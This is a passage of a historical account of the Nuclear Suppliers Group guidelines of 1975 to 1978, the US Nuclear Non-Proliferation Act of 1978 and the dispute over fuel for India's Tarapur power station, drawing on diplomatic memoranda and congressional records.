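A supplier veto determined the enrichment method in the deal. Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, but West Germany made those jointly with Britain and the Netherlands through a company called Urenco, and both partners refused to allow the export. West Germany instead offered its own jet-nozzle process, which blows uranium gas, mixed with a light gas, around a tight curve so that the heavier atoms swing to the outside. The process used vast amounts of electricity, and Peter Hermes, who led the West German negotiators, argued that this inefficiency would make it hard for Brazil to misuse. Bandarra notes that South Africa, which licensed the same technology in 1974, later used it for nuclear explosives.

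France's foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, set his conditions in the same weeks: the group should decide by consensus, its decisions should not apply to contracts already signed, and its meetings should be confidential. On 18 April Kissinger assured the French ambassador that these conditions would be met, and he then confirmed this in a letter. The United States also promised a sympathetic hearing for three French trade requests, including one for easier approval of reactor sales to the Soviet bloc. The suppliers met in London on 25 April, according to the National Security Archive, although a White House memorandum gives the date as 23 April.

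### The exploratory meeting and the first retreat

The April meeting was only exploratory, and it went more smoothly than the preparations had. *Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal*, sent to Kissinger from the National Security Council staff, reported that the seven broadly agreed on most of the American list: no explosives, IAEA safeguards on the exports, physical security, and the same conditions on anything the buyer passed on to a third country. They were also willing to consult one another about sales to unstable regions.

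The suppliers disagreed about sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. France did not object to multinational ownership of the plants, but it would not make their sale conditional on safeguards over the buyer's whole fuel cycle. West Germany generally sided with France. The other suppliers, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than France did.

The group worked by consensus, so France could veto full fuel-cycle safeguards. Its refusal would have had much the same effect without a formal rule, because Japan and Britain had nothing to gain from a condition that sent buyers to Paris. The Americans wrote a new paper for the next meeting, in June, with the strongest terms they thought France would accept. They had dropped full fuel-cycle safeguards after a single meeting.

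West Germany signed its agreement with Brazil on 27 June, before the suppliers had settled any rules. The sale would have passed even without France's condition on existing contracts. Vest judged its safeguards "quite stringent" and broadly consistent with what the suppliers were likely to agree. His one large reservation was that nothing in the text guaranteed West Germany a lasting role in running the enrichment and reprocessing plants, so Brazil would probably end up controlling a complete fuel cycle, though under inspection. Schmidt told the press that the Americans had not made "a single criticism". Vest asked Kissinger for permission to correct this with both governments, and Kissinger refused.

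### What three scopes of inspection would catch

By the autumn the argument had narrowed to how much of a buyer's nuclear programme inspectors should see. A hypothetical country might have one imported reactor, one that it built itself, and a reprocessing plant of its own design. If each reactor makes 9 kilograms of plutonium a year, the estimate for CIRUS, the country makes 18 kilograms a year. The IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kilograms.

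Under facility safeguards, inspectors account for the 9 kilograms of plutonium from the imported reactor and track it through the reprocessing plant. They have no right to inspect the home-built reactor or its fuel, so the country can separate the other 9 kilograms in the same plant and use it as it likes.

Under the contamination principle, a reprocessing plant comes under safeguards once it handles fuel from the imported reactor. If the country also reprocesses fuel from its home-built reactor there, inspectors at the plant see that reactor's plutonium too. They never enter the home-built reactor, but its plutonium can't be used in a weapon until the plant has separated it. If the country stores the imported reactor's used fuel and reprocesses only fuel from the home-built one, no safeguarded material enters the plant, and the principle has no effect.

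Under full-scope safeguards, inspectors cover both reactors and the plant from the start.

| Rule | Plutonium from the imported reactor | Plutonium from the home-built reactor | Total inspected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility safeguards | Inspected | Not inspected | 9 kg |
| Contamination principle, imported reactor's fuel kept in storage | Inspected | Not inspected | 9 kg |
| Contamination principle, both fuels reprocessed in one plant | Inspected | Inspected at the plant | 18 kg |
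| Full-scope safeguards | Inspected | Inspected | 18 kg |

Used fuel is easy to store, and a power station can run without reprocessing it. A country that wanted plutonium for weapons would therefore store its foreign fuel and reprocess only its own. The principle constrains countries that mix their fuels for convenience, the countries suppliers had least reason to fear. A government could also reprocess its own fuel first and let foreign fuel into the plant only after it had the plutonium it wanted.

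### Canada against France

Britain chaired the meetings and tried hardest to find a compromise. According to the priorities Stewart quotes for the summer of 1975, it wanted guidelines that every participant would accept, that did not affect its own status as a nuclear weapon state, and that did not burden a British industry that bought as well as sold. In August it suggested the contamination principle, as defined above, as a substitute for full-scope safeguards. The Americans replied that France would not accept full-scope safeguards, but might dislike contamination almost as much once it worked out the implications, and so settle for a compromise in which only the sale of sensitive equipment triggered full-scope safeguards.

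Before the third meeting, in mid-September, the British counted four of the seven suppliers in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more who would go along if France did. Canada led the argument for them, and "full-scope" was its term. France answered that such a condition was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and in private talks with the Americans it called the idea "alien" to its philosophy. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Embassy London telegram 14177 to State Department* (1975), the French proposed a "traditional interpretation" of the contamination principle as the practical equivalent of what Canada wanted. The Wilson Center summarizes this interpretation as safeguards on whatever the exported facilities produced. It is narrower than the British version and covers 9 of the 18 kilograms in the example.

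France's argument was consistent. Having refused to sign the NPT, it could hardly make its customers accept the treaty's central demand. It also expected developing countries to accuse it of ganging up with the other suppliers. French officials told the British that France would harmonise the rules so that no supplier weakened safeguards to win an order. Canada could reply that a condition of sale imposes nothing on anyone, because a country that dislikes the terms need not buy. But that reply worked only if buyers had no other supplier, and they could turn to France.

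The United States could have settled the matter only by confronting France, and Elliott and Lodal advised against it in a memorandum to Kissinger that September. They thought Washington could probably isolate France and West Germany but had little leverage over either through its peaceful nuclear exports. Washington had also promised not to isolate France, and a confrontation might make the talks collapse. Elliott and Lodal pointed to progress since the previous autumn, when Washington did not know whether France would apply any safeguards at all. They acknowledged that the agreement they foresaw would permit the Brazilian sale and the reprocessing plants that France had arranged to supply to South Korea and Pakistan. Kissinger initialled his approval.

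The Americans stayed out of the argument between Canada and France. On 15 October Kissinger had lunch with Trudeau in Ottawa, and Trudeau complained about the "crass business interests" that called the spread of nuclear weapons an insoluble problem and kept selling. Kissinger replied that "an effort must be made", although his own delegation was not backing Canada.

The compromise consisted of a text and a footnote. The fourth paragraph of the guidelines would require safeguards only on the supplied items, and France would state its own position separately. *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file, records London's belief that Canada would accept this, and Canada did. Canada also got a fifth paragraph, the most France would accept, under which the suppliers would "jointly reconsider" their safeguards requirements whenever appropriate.

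### The guidelines of November 1975

The seven finished the text in early November 1975, and the French government accepted it near the end of the month. *Memorandum From David Elliott and John Marcum* told the White House that the text was a set of common policies that each government would adopt for itself, not an international agreement. The wording became public in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978). All of the provisions apply to exports to states without nuclear weapons.

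The buyer's government had to give a formal assurance excluding any use that would result in "any nuclear explosive device". That wording made no exception for peaceful explosions, as India had called its 1974 test.

Suppliers would transfer items on the trigger list only under IAEA safeguards, and would make exceptions only after consulting the others. The list started from the Zangger Committee's and covered reactors, reprocessing, enrichment and fuel fabrication plants, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. It left out only the smallest reactors, those designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, or about one-ninetieth of what CIRUS made.

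If a supplier transferred a reprocessing, enrichment or heavy-water plant, or the technology for one, the guidelines also required safeguards on any plant of the same type that the buyer built later. For at least twenty years after the first such plant started up, suppliers would presume that a similar one used their technology, and the buyer could not dispute this. Without this rule, the most original in the guidelines, a buyer could learn from one inspected plant and build an uninspected copy.

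Buyers had to give nuclear material agreed levels of physical protection. Two kilograms or more of separated plutonium fell in the highest category, which required guards, constant surveillance and access only for people the authorities had found trustworthy.

A buyer could retransfer listed items only to a country that gave the same assurances. It also needed the original supplier's consent to retransfer sensitive plants and their technology, heavy water or weapons-usable material.

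Under the group's guidelines, suppliers "should exercise restraint" in selling sensitive plants, technology and weapons-usable material, and should encourage buyers to accept a foreign partner in such plants. An imported enrichment plant could not produce uranium containing more than 20 per cent uranium-235 without the supplier's consent.

The last provision uses weak verbs, and the Americans had wanted stronger ones. The State Department's *Discussion Paper Prepared by the Verification Panel Working Group*, the draft for the June meeting, shows what the suppliers gave up in five months.

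| Subject | American draft, June 1975 | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Supplier takes direct part in policy decisions and operations | Suppliers encourage foreign participation |
| Where the buyer may reprocess and store plutonium | Only in facilities acceptable to both sides | Suppliers try to include such a clause when "appropriate and practicable" |
| Passing items to a third country | Supplier's consent for every listed item | Consent for sensitive items; the same assurances for the rest |
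| Enrichment above 20 per cent | Supplier's written consent | Supplier's consent |

For anyone concerned about India, the most serious loss was the veto over reprocessing. Canada already required its own customers to accept one, but the suppliers as a group promised only to seek such a veto.

If the guidelines had existed in 1956, Canada would have had to put CIRUS under IAEA inspection and obtain an explicit promise that it would not be used for explosions, and the United States would have had to do the same for its heavy water. Those conditions would have closed the route India took, but they would not have stopped India from building a reactor itself. The rule on copies did not extend to reactors, so it would not have covered India's own versions of the Rajasthan design. The guidelines also did not cover what Indian engineers had learned in Canada, because they defined technology as technical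 data "in physical form". They did not cover dual-use items either, which Pakistan was about to buy in quantity.

Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but would not prevent a country from developing weapons by its own efforts. The talks may have influenced the suppliers more than the text of the guidelines suggests. In January 1976 Elliott and Marcum reported that the talks had made both France and West Germany more alert to the danger, and that France had reportedly decided to sell no more reprocessing technology, a decision that apparently covered the plant for South Korea. This was an American reading of French intentions, and the United States was also pressing France outside the group, so the change cannot be attributed to the meetings alone.

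### Enlargement and the Carter administration

The group had seven members and intended to grow, but inviting one country could mean having to invite others. Members considered Australia, which had uranium to sell, but decided against it because they would then have had to invite South Africa, Niger and Gabon. The United States was reluctant to ask Brazil, partly because it did not want to discuss Brazil's programme in front of the Soviet Union. Some officials worried that the Dutch would insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT members, which France would have rejected as discriminatory. In November 1975 the group even discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

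Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland joined during 1976. Switzerland waited until it had ratified the NPT and joined in April 1977, bringing the group to fifteen members. Each new member gained a veto over changes to the guidelines, which required unanimous consent.

The first attempts to strengthen the text failed. In June 1976 the United States asked for lasting restraints on enrichment and reprocessing exports. Most members, including France, were receptive, but West Germany was uneasy because of Brazil. In November Britain proposed that a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy* (2023), which summarises the British chairman's report, explains that the November meeting made little progress because Jimmy Carter had just won the US presidential election, and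 the outgoing administration's delegates could neither propose nor accept anything until he took office.

Carter reversed Kissinger's approach, and from 1977 American diplomats lobbied openly for full-scope safeguards. At the April meeting, Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint draft to write them into the guidelines. Most delegations backed it, but France did not. According to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912*, the summary of a British file on the meeting, this was the third meeting in a row at which the members failed to agree on any change. Canada wanted to go further than the joint draft, with a binding declaration that replaced "should" with "shall", and a duty to suspend cooperation with offenders, according to *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912*.

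The Soviet Union, a member of the group, favored strict rules. It had sponsored the NPT, exported few reactors, and did not want West Germany or any other new country to get the bomb, so it had little to lose from them. When the guidelines appeared, Czechoslovakia and Poland announced that they would supply only countries with full-scope safeguards, and the Soviet Union and East Germany pledged to keep working for a common rule.

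West Germany's position is less clear. *Carter. NLC-7-27-9-2-4* (2021) summarises a memorandum in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told the president that Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union had clearly supported full-scope safeguards and that only France opposed them. Yet Wilson Center's *State Department telegram 222114 to U.S. Embassy Paris* (1977) describes both France and West Germany as still opposed that September. West Germany's support may have depended on France's, since the British count of 1975 included two suppliers who would accept the rule if France did. West Germany could offer such support without having to adopt the rule as long as France refused, and Brzezinski may have taken it at face value.

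### The charge of a cartel

France had asked for confidentiality partly so that the group would not look like a bloc, but the secrecy made it look like one. Reports leaked from the start. In 1975 the Financial Times described the state of the talks in some detail, and the British worried that they would lose French cooperation because of the article. Governments outside the group knew that the main sellers of nuclear technology were meeting privately to set the terms on which everyone else could buy it.

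The critics had a reasonable case. The members were competitors, and they said they wanted to remove safeguards from "the field of commercial competition". Agreeing not to undercut one another on a term of sale is part of what a cartel does, even if the term is inspection instead of price. Some members also stood to gain. American advisers had predicted in 1974 that France would want to limit the spread of enrichment because new plants would hurt its own investment. Bandarra found that analysts in Bonn compared the London group to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation.

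Buyers who had joined the NPT had a further grievance. They had agreed to open their whole programmes to inspection in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Yet under the guidelines, suppliers were to show the same restraint towards them as towards Brazil, which had accepted inspection only of what it imported. France had insisted on the same guidelines for treaty members and non-members so that nobody could accuse it of discrimination. As a result, joining the treaty earned a buyer nothing extra from the suppliers.

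The word "cartel" fits badly in other ways. The guidelines do not mention prices or divide up orders, and the members still competed hard. West Germany beat France and the United States to the Brazilian contract by offering to transfer more technology than they would. Buyers' neighbours also had an interest in the rules, since a country with an uninspected reprocessing plant threatens them first. None of this helped the group much, because outsiders had not seen the guidelines and could not judge them.

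### Why the meetings stopped

Carter cared most about reprocessing. On 7 April 1977 he announced a policy opposing it at home and abroad, arguing that uranium was plentiful and that power stations could use their fuel once and store it. The governments that had quarrelled with Canada over reprocessing did not accept this either. The suppliers' group, with its vetoes and fixed agenda, was a poor forum for persuading them. At the April meeting the Americans presented their alternative, an international nuclear fuel cycle evaluation programme (INFCEP), to study how countries could expand nuclear power with less risk of spreading weapons. It would look at fuel guarantees, ways to stretch uranium supplies, storage of used fuel, and reactors that ran on fuel unsuited to weapons.

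The study gave every government a reason to wait, because nobody wanted to settle the conditions for reprocessing while experts were examining whether a safer technique existed. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had put off the full-scope question. In the early 1980s the study concluded, in effect, that there was no technical fix.

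Before the September 1977 meeting, French officials said that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives and talked of withdrawing or of opposing any more meetings. Washington persuaded them not to leave. The members met on 20 and 21 September and agreed to publish the guidelines through the IAEA. The State Department had been reluctant to publish, not least because the text did not require full-scope safeguards, but it wanted to dispel talk of a "secret cartel". Nye foresaw that publication would help France argue that the group had nothing left to do.

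Stewart writes that France openly opposed a new meeting in June 1977, but the French officials he quotes mention "the published guidelines", so the conversation probably took place in 1978. They expected developing countries to see any meeting as a plan to tighten the rules again, though they said they would not block one if everyone else wanted it. *Pages 15-17 from FCO 661098* (2023), from a British file of 1978, adds that West Germany opposed a meeting before the fuel-cycle study ended and had apparently agreed its position with France. Stewart lists West Germany among the states that pushed for more meetings, but he may be describing an earlier period. Several governments also wanted to wait until after the 1980 NPT review conference, where nuclear export controls were already a contentious subject.

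The full group did not meet again until 1991. Stewart blames France's refusal for the deadlock, but he faults the other members for choosing to stop meeting when they could have set the safeguards question aside and worked on others. Britain had wanted a permanent working arrangement in Vienna since 1975. Without one, it had to approach other governments one at a time when it learned that Pakistan was trying to buy enrichment equipment.

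The fifteen governments sent their letters to the IAEA on 11 January 1978, and the agency published them in February as an information circular, INFCIRC/254. The covering letters show how little the common text had settled. Canada promised to follow the guidelines "as well as other principles considered pertinent by it", which meant its own full-scope rule. Italy reserved its rights under the NPT's promise of peaceful technology. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they lacked the laws to carry out the provisions on technology. The United States and France signed the same letter, without reservations, but Congress was finishing a law that would require full-scope safeguards in countries buying American nuclear exports, whether or not France agreed.

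## The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 and the Tarapur fuel dispute

President Carter signed the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act* on 10 March 1978, while France was still blocking full-scope safeguards in the London group. Carter's own, milder bill would have required full-scope safeguards only in new agreements, and left the president to propose a wider rule after renegotiating the old ones. Members of Congress wanted a fixed date, and the House and Senate bills both cut off nuclear exports after eighteen months to any state without nuclear weapons that had not opened its whole nuclear programme to inspection. Joseph Nye of the State Department told House members in May 1977 that this cutoff was a "guillotine".

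The administration feared that a unilateral American rule would drive buyers to other suppliers or to making their own fuel. Canada had faced the same objection to its 1976 policy. Congress kept the rule but made it easier for the president to waive, and it required votes in both houses to overturn a waiver, where the first drafts had required only one. It also tied the deadline to the date of a licence application, and that wording later caused a long dispute. The House committee expected the rule to affect India and South Africa most.

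### How an export decision ran

To export a reactor or reactor fuel, an American company needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent five-member agency that also regulates American nuclear power stations. McManus and Marshall, who worked on the licensing steps as officials at the US arms control agency, describe them in *United States Nuclear Export Controls* (1980).

1. The commission sent the application to the departments of State, Energy, Defense and Commerce and to the arms control agency. State drafted a judgment within thirty days on whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security", and the others had ten days to comment. If they disagreed, the dispute went to an interagency group and, if necessary, to the president. The law allowed sixty days for this stage unless the secretary of state granted more.
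2. The commission then decided whether the export met the conditions in the law. It relied on the buyer's assurances and whatever else the government knew. If the conditions were met, it had to issue the licence.
3. If the commission could not make that finding, it published its reasons and sent the application to the president. He could authorise the export by executive order if withholding it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. He could also step in if the commission had not acted within 120 days of the executive branch's judgment.
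4. The president's order then went to Congress for sixty days of continuous session, a count that left out longer adjournments. The export could not go ahead if both houses passed a resolution against it. The president could not veto the resolution, and the law limited debate to ten hours, so a minority of senators could not talk it to death.

Without any extensions, a contested export could take 60 + 120 + 60 = 240 days, plus any days when Congress was away. (In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress could not overturn executive decisions by resolutions that bypass the president, which undermined the last step.)

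Congress had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decide only whether a buyer met the legal conditions, and left foreign policy to the president. Richard Kennedy, one of the commissioners, thought this confusing because a foreign government would have to guess whom to believe when the State Department recommended a sale, the commission refused it, and the president then overruled the commission.

### The conditions

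The act worked mostly by adding sections to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 127 set six conditions that applied at once:

- IAEA safeguards on the export, on earlier American exports under the same agreement, and on any plutonium made with them.
- No use of any of these in a nuclear explosive, or in research on one.
- Adequate physical security.
- No transfer to another country without American consent.
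- No reprocessing without American consent.
- For enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology, the same conditions on anything the buyer built with it.

The first two conditions also covered goods the buyer already had. Together they would have closed the gaps in the American heavy-water contract for CIRUS.

The Act's reprocessing condition went further than the London guidelines, in which suppliers promised only to seek such a clause. When a buyer asked for consent to reprocess, the secretaries of energy and state had to judge whether doing so would significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give most weight to whether the United States would have "timely warning" of a diversion, well before the buyer could turn the plutonium into a bomb. For plants that had handled power-reactor fuel before March 1978, officials only had to try to meet this standard.

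The European Community did not meet the reprocessing condition, because its agreement with the United States gave Washington no right of consent over reprocessing. Congress gave such partners thirty days to agree to talks and another twenty-three months to conclude them. After that the president could extend the exemption a year at a time, as Carter did in 1980 and Ronald Reagan in 1981. India had no such exemption from the next condition.

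Section 128 made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for states without nuclear weapons. It applied to any licence application filed after 10 September 1979, eighteen months after the act, and to any earlier application whose first export would occur on or after 10 March 1980. The president could waive the condition unless both houses voted to block the waiver. Each waiver covered one country for a year, and the next licence after that went back to Congress.

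Under section 129, the United States would end nuclear exports to any state without nuclear weapons that exploded a nuclear device, broke or ended its IAEA safeguards, or worked on making nuclear explosives and did not make enough progress towards stopping. It would also cut off any country that helped another to make a bomb or, with some exceptions, agreed to sell reprocessing technology to a state without nuclear weapons. The section covered only conduct after it took effect, so it did not apply to India's 1974 test or West Germany's 1975 agreement with Brazil. The president could waive this section too, subject to Congress.

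Section 123 listed nine terms for new cooperation agreements. Most repeated the export conditions in stronger form. The buyer had to accept safeguards on American supplies for as long as it held them, even if the agreement ended. It also had to promise not to use those supplies for any military purpose, and it could store plutonium only where the United States agreed. The United States could demand its goods back if the buyer exploded a device or ended its safeguards. These terms addressed the possibility that a buyer would claim its promises ended when supply did, as India was already arguing about Tarapur.

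### Assured fuel and renegotiated agreements

In return for accepting these terms, the act committed the United States to supplying fuel reliably to countries with sound non-proliferation policies. It also directed the Department of Energy to plan more enrichment capacity and told the president to seek an international nuclear fuel authority that would guarantee supplies. Until that authority existed, he was to propose a stockpile of low-enriched uranium large enough to produce 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, about a year's output from a hundred large reactors. Countries could store used fuel in international repositories and receive compensation for the energy left in it, giving them less reason to reprocess it.

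The president was to seek to limit the offer to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, made no nuclear explosives, built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants and put existing ones under international management. A country that wanted a secure fuel supply would have to give up the plants that could provide it independently, in exchange for a guarantee that did not yet exist.

Section 404 required the president to start renegotiating all existing agreements immediately to meet the standard for new ones. The act allowed the earlier agreements to continue without rewriting them, and it preserved US rights under them. But the commission could no longer license an export that failed the new conditions, so a partner could lose its fuel supply even while its old agreement remained in force.

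According to McManus and Marshall, by early 1981 Canada, Australia and the IAEA had accepted new or amended agreements, and the United States had signed others with Indonesia, Colombia, Peru and Morocco. Canada and Australia, both uranium exporters with strict safeguards policies, had little to object to. Negotiations with the European Community and India were harder.

### Tarapur

Tarapur is a power station north of Bombay with two American-built reactors. Unlike CIRUS and the Rajasthan reactors, they run on enriched uranium, which India could not make in the quantities it needed. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply all the enriched uranium the station needed until 1993. India promised to use no other fuel there, to accept safeguards, not to reprocess the fuel without American agreement, and not to use it for "atomic weapons" or any other military purpose.

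The agreement did not mention peaceful explosions, but after the 1974 test India confirmed that it would use the fuel only for the needs of the power station. By 1980 India had received more than 200 tons of American fuel and, as far as the State Department knew, had kept its promises. The United States had leverage that Canada had lacked, because India depended on it for fuel and inspectors were already in the station.

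India refused to open its other nuclear plants to inspection until every country did the same, including those with nuclear weapons. It also said its obligations at Tarapur would last only as long as the United States kept supplying the station with fuel.

The first Tarapur application under the act reached the commission within weeks of its passage. The commission could not approve it and referred it to Carter, who authorised the shipment on 27 April 1978. The House let his decision stand in July. In March 1979 the commission approved the next shipment itself, over the dissent of Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford. Their opinion, attached to Bickwit's *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1980), explains why Tarapur failed even the immediate conditions.

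Section 127 required an assurance that India would keep American fuel, including past shipments, under safeguards and out of explosives. India gave one that applied only while the supply continued. Section 128 would end the supply within a year unless India accepted full-scope safeguards. Congress had hoped India would accept them before the deadline, but India refused. The act itself would therefore probably cause the assurance to lapse, and Gilinsky and Bradford argued that the commission could not accept a promise with such a foreseeable end.

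John Ahearne, another commissioner, voted for the 1979 shipment partly because Morarji Desai, then India's prime minister, had turned away from nuclear explosions. Indira Gandhi returned to power in January 1980. She said India would use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes but did not rule out peaceful nuclear "experiments".

### The dispute over the grace period

Two more fuel applications were pending, which India's agents had filed on 20 September 1978 and 17 August 1979. Each covered about 19.9 tonnes of uranium enriched to no more than about 2.7 per cent. Both were filed before the September 1979 cut-off and requested shipment before March 1980, but on 10 March 1980 neither shipment had left the United States.

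The US government had caused the delay. The State Department took six months to recommend the first licence. The commission then asked questions and, after the Indian government changed, requested a fresh assessment in August 1979. The department did not answer until May 1980, nearly nine months later.

*The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (US Senate, 1980), a record of Senate hearings, includes both sides of the argument. The State Department's lawyers relied on the difference between two verbs in Section 128, which covered an application that "is filed" after one date or under which the first export "would occur" after another. They took "would occur" to mean the shipping date that the applicant had reasonably planned. A Senate report explained that Congress had added the second date to stop exporters from filing many applications for future years just before the deadline.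 The lawyers said that India had asked for ordinary annual supplies, so nobody was evading the deadline, and that India should not lose the fuel because American officials were slow.

Leonard Bickwit, the commission's general counsel, considered this reading "not defensible". He took "would occur" to refer to the actual shipping date, and quoted committee reports and speeches that described a firm cut-off. He also pointed to a South African application for highly enriched uranium, pending since 1975. On the State Department's reading, the government could approve it in 1985 without full-scope safeguards, because the applicant had once expected to ship before 1980. He noted that Congress had provided for hard cases by allowing the president to waive the rule.

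The department had a good answer to part of this. Some of Bickwit's best evidence, including Nye's "guillotine", concerned the original bills, which Congress had amended after the administration complained, so it was a poor guide to the final act. But Bickwit had also quoted Nye telling Congress in May 1978, after the act had passed, that a buyer must have all its activities under safeguards within two years "as a condition for U.S. supply after that time". The department's memorandum did not address that statement. An official's remark after the vote cannot prove what Congress meant, but it does suggest that the State Department had once read the date as a deadline.

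On the text alone, the question was closer than Bickwit acknowledged. Two months earlier, another of the commission's legal offices, looking at a shipment to Spain, had called it "extremely close" and leaned only slightly towards a deadline. The stronger argument for Bickwit's reading is practical, since it let officials decide a case by checking dates, whereas the State Department's reading required them to work out what an exporter had reasonably expected years before.

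Carter could authorise the shipments whether or not the grace period covered the applications, but the answer affected what his decision would mean afterwards. If the applications were covered, the shipments were among the last sales under the old terms, and if not, he was waiving the act's central rule the first time it applied to India. The State Department's lawyers said openly that this was why they had argued the point.

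### The refusal and the override

On 16 May 1980 the commission declined to issue the two fuel licences, along with five for replacement parts. The formal vote was 4–0, and Commissioner Kennedy was absent but would have agreed. The commissioners found that the full-scope safeguards requirement applied to the fuel and that India's conditional assurances failed the immediate criteria as well. They added that they were not recommending against the export.

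Members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission differed on what Carter should do. Gilinsky thought full-scope safeguards were the heart of the act and that an exemption for India would prompt requests from other countries. Joseph Hendrie replied that no other agreement tied the buyer's promises to fuel for one particular power station, so India could be exempted without setting a precedent. Kennedy wanted Carter to approve the sale and compared refusal to cutting off one's own nose.

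The administration had announced its intentions nine days before the commission ruled. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the senators on 19 June that Carter had authorised the exports. If the United States refused, he said, India might consider itself free to reprocess the fuel, leave the safeguards agreement or ignore the American veto on other uses. No country had ever withdrawn from IAEA safeguards on a plant. Supplying the fuel would keep India's obligations in force for another year or two and let the talks continue.

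Christopher also gave wider reasons for supplying the fuel. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and the Soviet Union had just sold India $1.6 billion of arms on generous terms. He expected the Soviets to offer the fuel if the United States did not. Mrs Gandhi had moved from an uncritical view of the invasion to calling for a Soviet withdrawal, and the administration wanted to encourage her.

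Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against the sale, called the used fuel at Tarapur "a kind of hostage". It held more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, about 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Rowen argued that because India considered itself free of its obligations once the agreement expired in 1993, supplying fuel would only postpone the problem, and the United States would have to make the same concession each time India asked. Senator Abraham Ribicoff said that Washington had already made two concessions, by not protesting India's use of American heavy water for the 1974 device and by continuing to ship fuel in 1979, and had gained nothing in the talks. Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Christopher that the same reasons could be used again the next year. Christopher answered that these applications were unique, but he did not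 rule out more.

The two sides also disagreed about whether India needed the fuel soon. The State Department said that Tarapur had been running below capacity to save fuel, and that its fresh supply was almost gone by August 1979. Gilinsky understood that India had enough to run the station until the beginning of 1983. Probably the State Department was counting fresh stock at full power and Gilinsky was counting all the fuel on hand at current output. If Gilinsky was right, the urgency was diplomatic, because Carter could have refused or waited without causing power cuts in western India.

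### The votes

Before the announcement, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told Carter in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter* that a resolution against the sale might pass the House but was unlikely to pass the Senate. He based this forecast on Christopher's private meeting with eight senators. The resolution narrowly failed in the Senate.

| Date | Body | For blocking the fuel | Against |
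|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 1978 | House, on the first shipment under the act | 181 | 227 |
| 10 September 1980 | Senate Foreign Relations Committee | 8 | 7 |
| 18 September 1980 | House | 298 | 98 |
| 24 September 1980 | Senate | 46 | 48 |

Senator John Glenn, who had done the most to write the act, led the Senate opposition. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uranium sale refuels nuclear debate* reports that the committee voted at his urging and that the administration lobbied intensively before the final vote. The full Senate debated for more than seven hours, according to the New York Times account in the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

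Across both houses, 344 members voted to block the fuel and 146 to allow it. The shipments went ahead because blocking them required a majority in each house, and the Senate fell short. Two senators changing sides would have stopped them. The 1977 draft of the law allowed either house to overturn a waiver, so the House vote alone would have been enough. Congress had given up that power to win the administration's support for the bill.

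The White House's *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), a statement issued after the vote, said the decision would support talks on bringing all of India's nuclear plants under safeguards. India did not accept safeguards on all of its plants.

### Who had broken the contract?

India held that the United States would breach their 1963 agreement if it cut off fuel. The United States had promised to fuel the station for its whole life, and India had promised to buy fuel for it from nobody else. India had kept its side, and the agreement did not require full-scope safeguards. India argued that a law Congress passed fifteen years later could not add a condition to an agreement between two governments, and that if one party stopped performing, the other was released.

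Gilinsky and Bradford gave the best American reply in 1979. They pointed to the fuel contract of 17 May 1966, which put the agreement into effect. In it, India agreed to comply with American law on nuclear material, including later changes in "the law or policies" of the United States. A 1971 amendment made the buyer responsible for obtaining the necessary licences. They argued that if India did not meet section 128, India was the party failing to comply, and the United States owed no fuel until it did.

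That argument is strong for the fuel contract but weaker for the 1963 agreement. If taken to its limit, it would let the United States cancel its main promise at any time by passing a law, while India still could not buy fuel elsewhere. The State Department did not rely on the argument in public. Christopher described the American supply obligation as real and worried that defaulting would hurt the country's reputation for reliability.

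India's argument also had a weakness, because a broken US promise to supply fuel would not by itself entitle India to do as it pleased with the fuel it had already received. A buyer who can't get further deliveries is usually still bound by the terms on which it accepted the earlier ones. The 1963 agreement left room for the dispute because it did not say what would happen to the fuel if supplies stopped. Section 123 addressed this gap by requiring safeguards to continue after an agreement ended, but only in agreements not yet signed.

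### French fuel

The 1980 vote settled only two shipments. The next application would have reopened the dispute, and supporters could no longer have argued that it fell within the grace period. The Reagan administration could either waive the full-scope safeguards requirement outright or stop supplying fuel and risk losing the safeguards on the fuel already at Tarapur.

In July 1982, when Mrs Gandhi visited Washington, the two governments announced that France would supply low-enriched uranium for Tarapur in place of the United States. The 1963 agreement would otherwise stay in force, including its IAEA safeguards. India and France concluded a supply arrangement that November. France did not require full-scope safeguards, and it supplied the station until the 1963 agreement expired in 1993. India eventually turned to Russia for fuel.

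The arrangement kept more than a ton of plutonium under inspection and let the United States avoid both breaching its contract and granting a waiver. It also showed India that it could outlast the American condition. India's other plants stayed closed to inspectors, and the two governments still disagreed about whether India could reprocess the used fuel without American consent. Enriched uranium had seemed to give Washington leverage in 1978, but that leverage depended on no other supplier being willing to step in, and the United States itself had helped to arrange one.

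### The review of May 1981

Congress had ordered a study of the act after three years. Its audit agency, the General Accounting Office, published the study on 21 May 1981 as *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified*, after the Tarapur votes and before the French arrangement.

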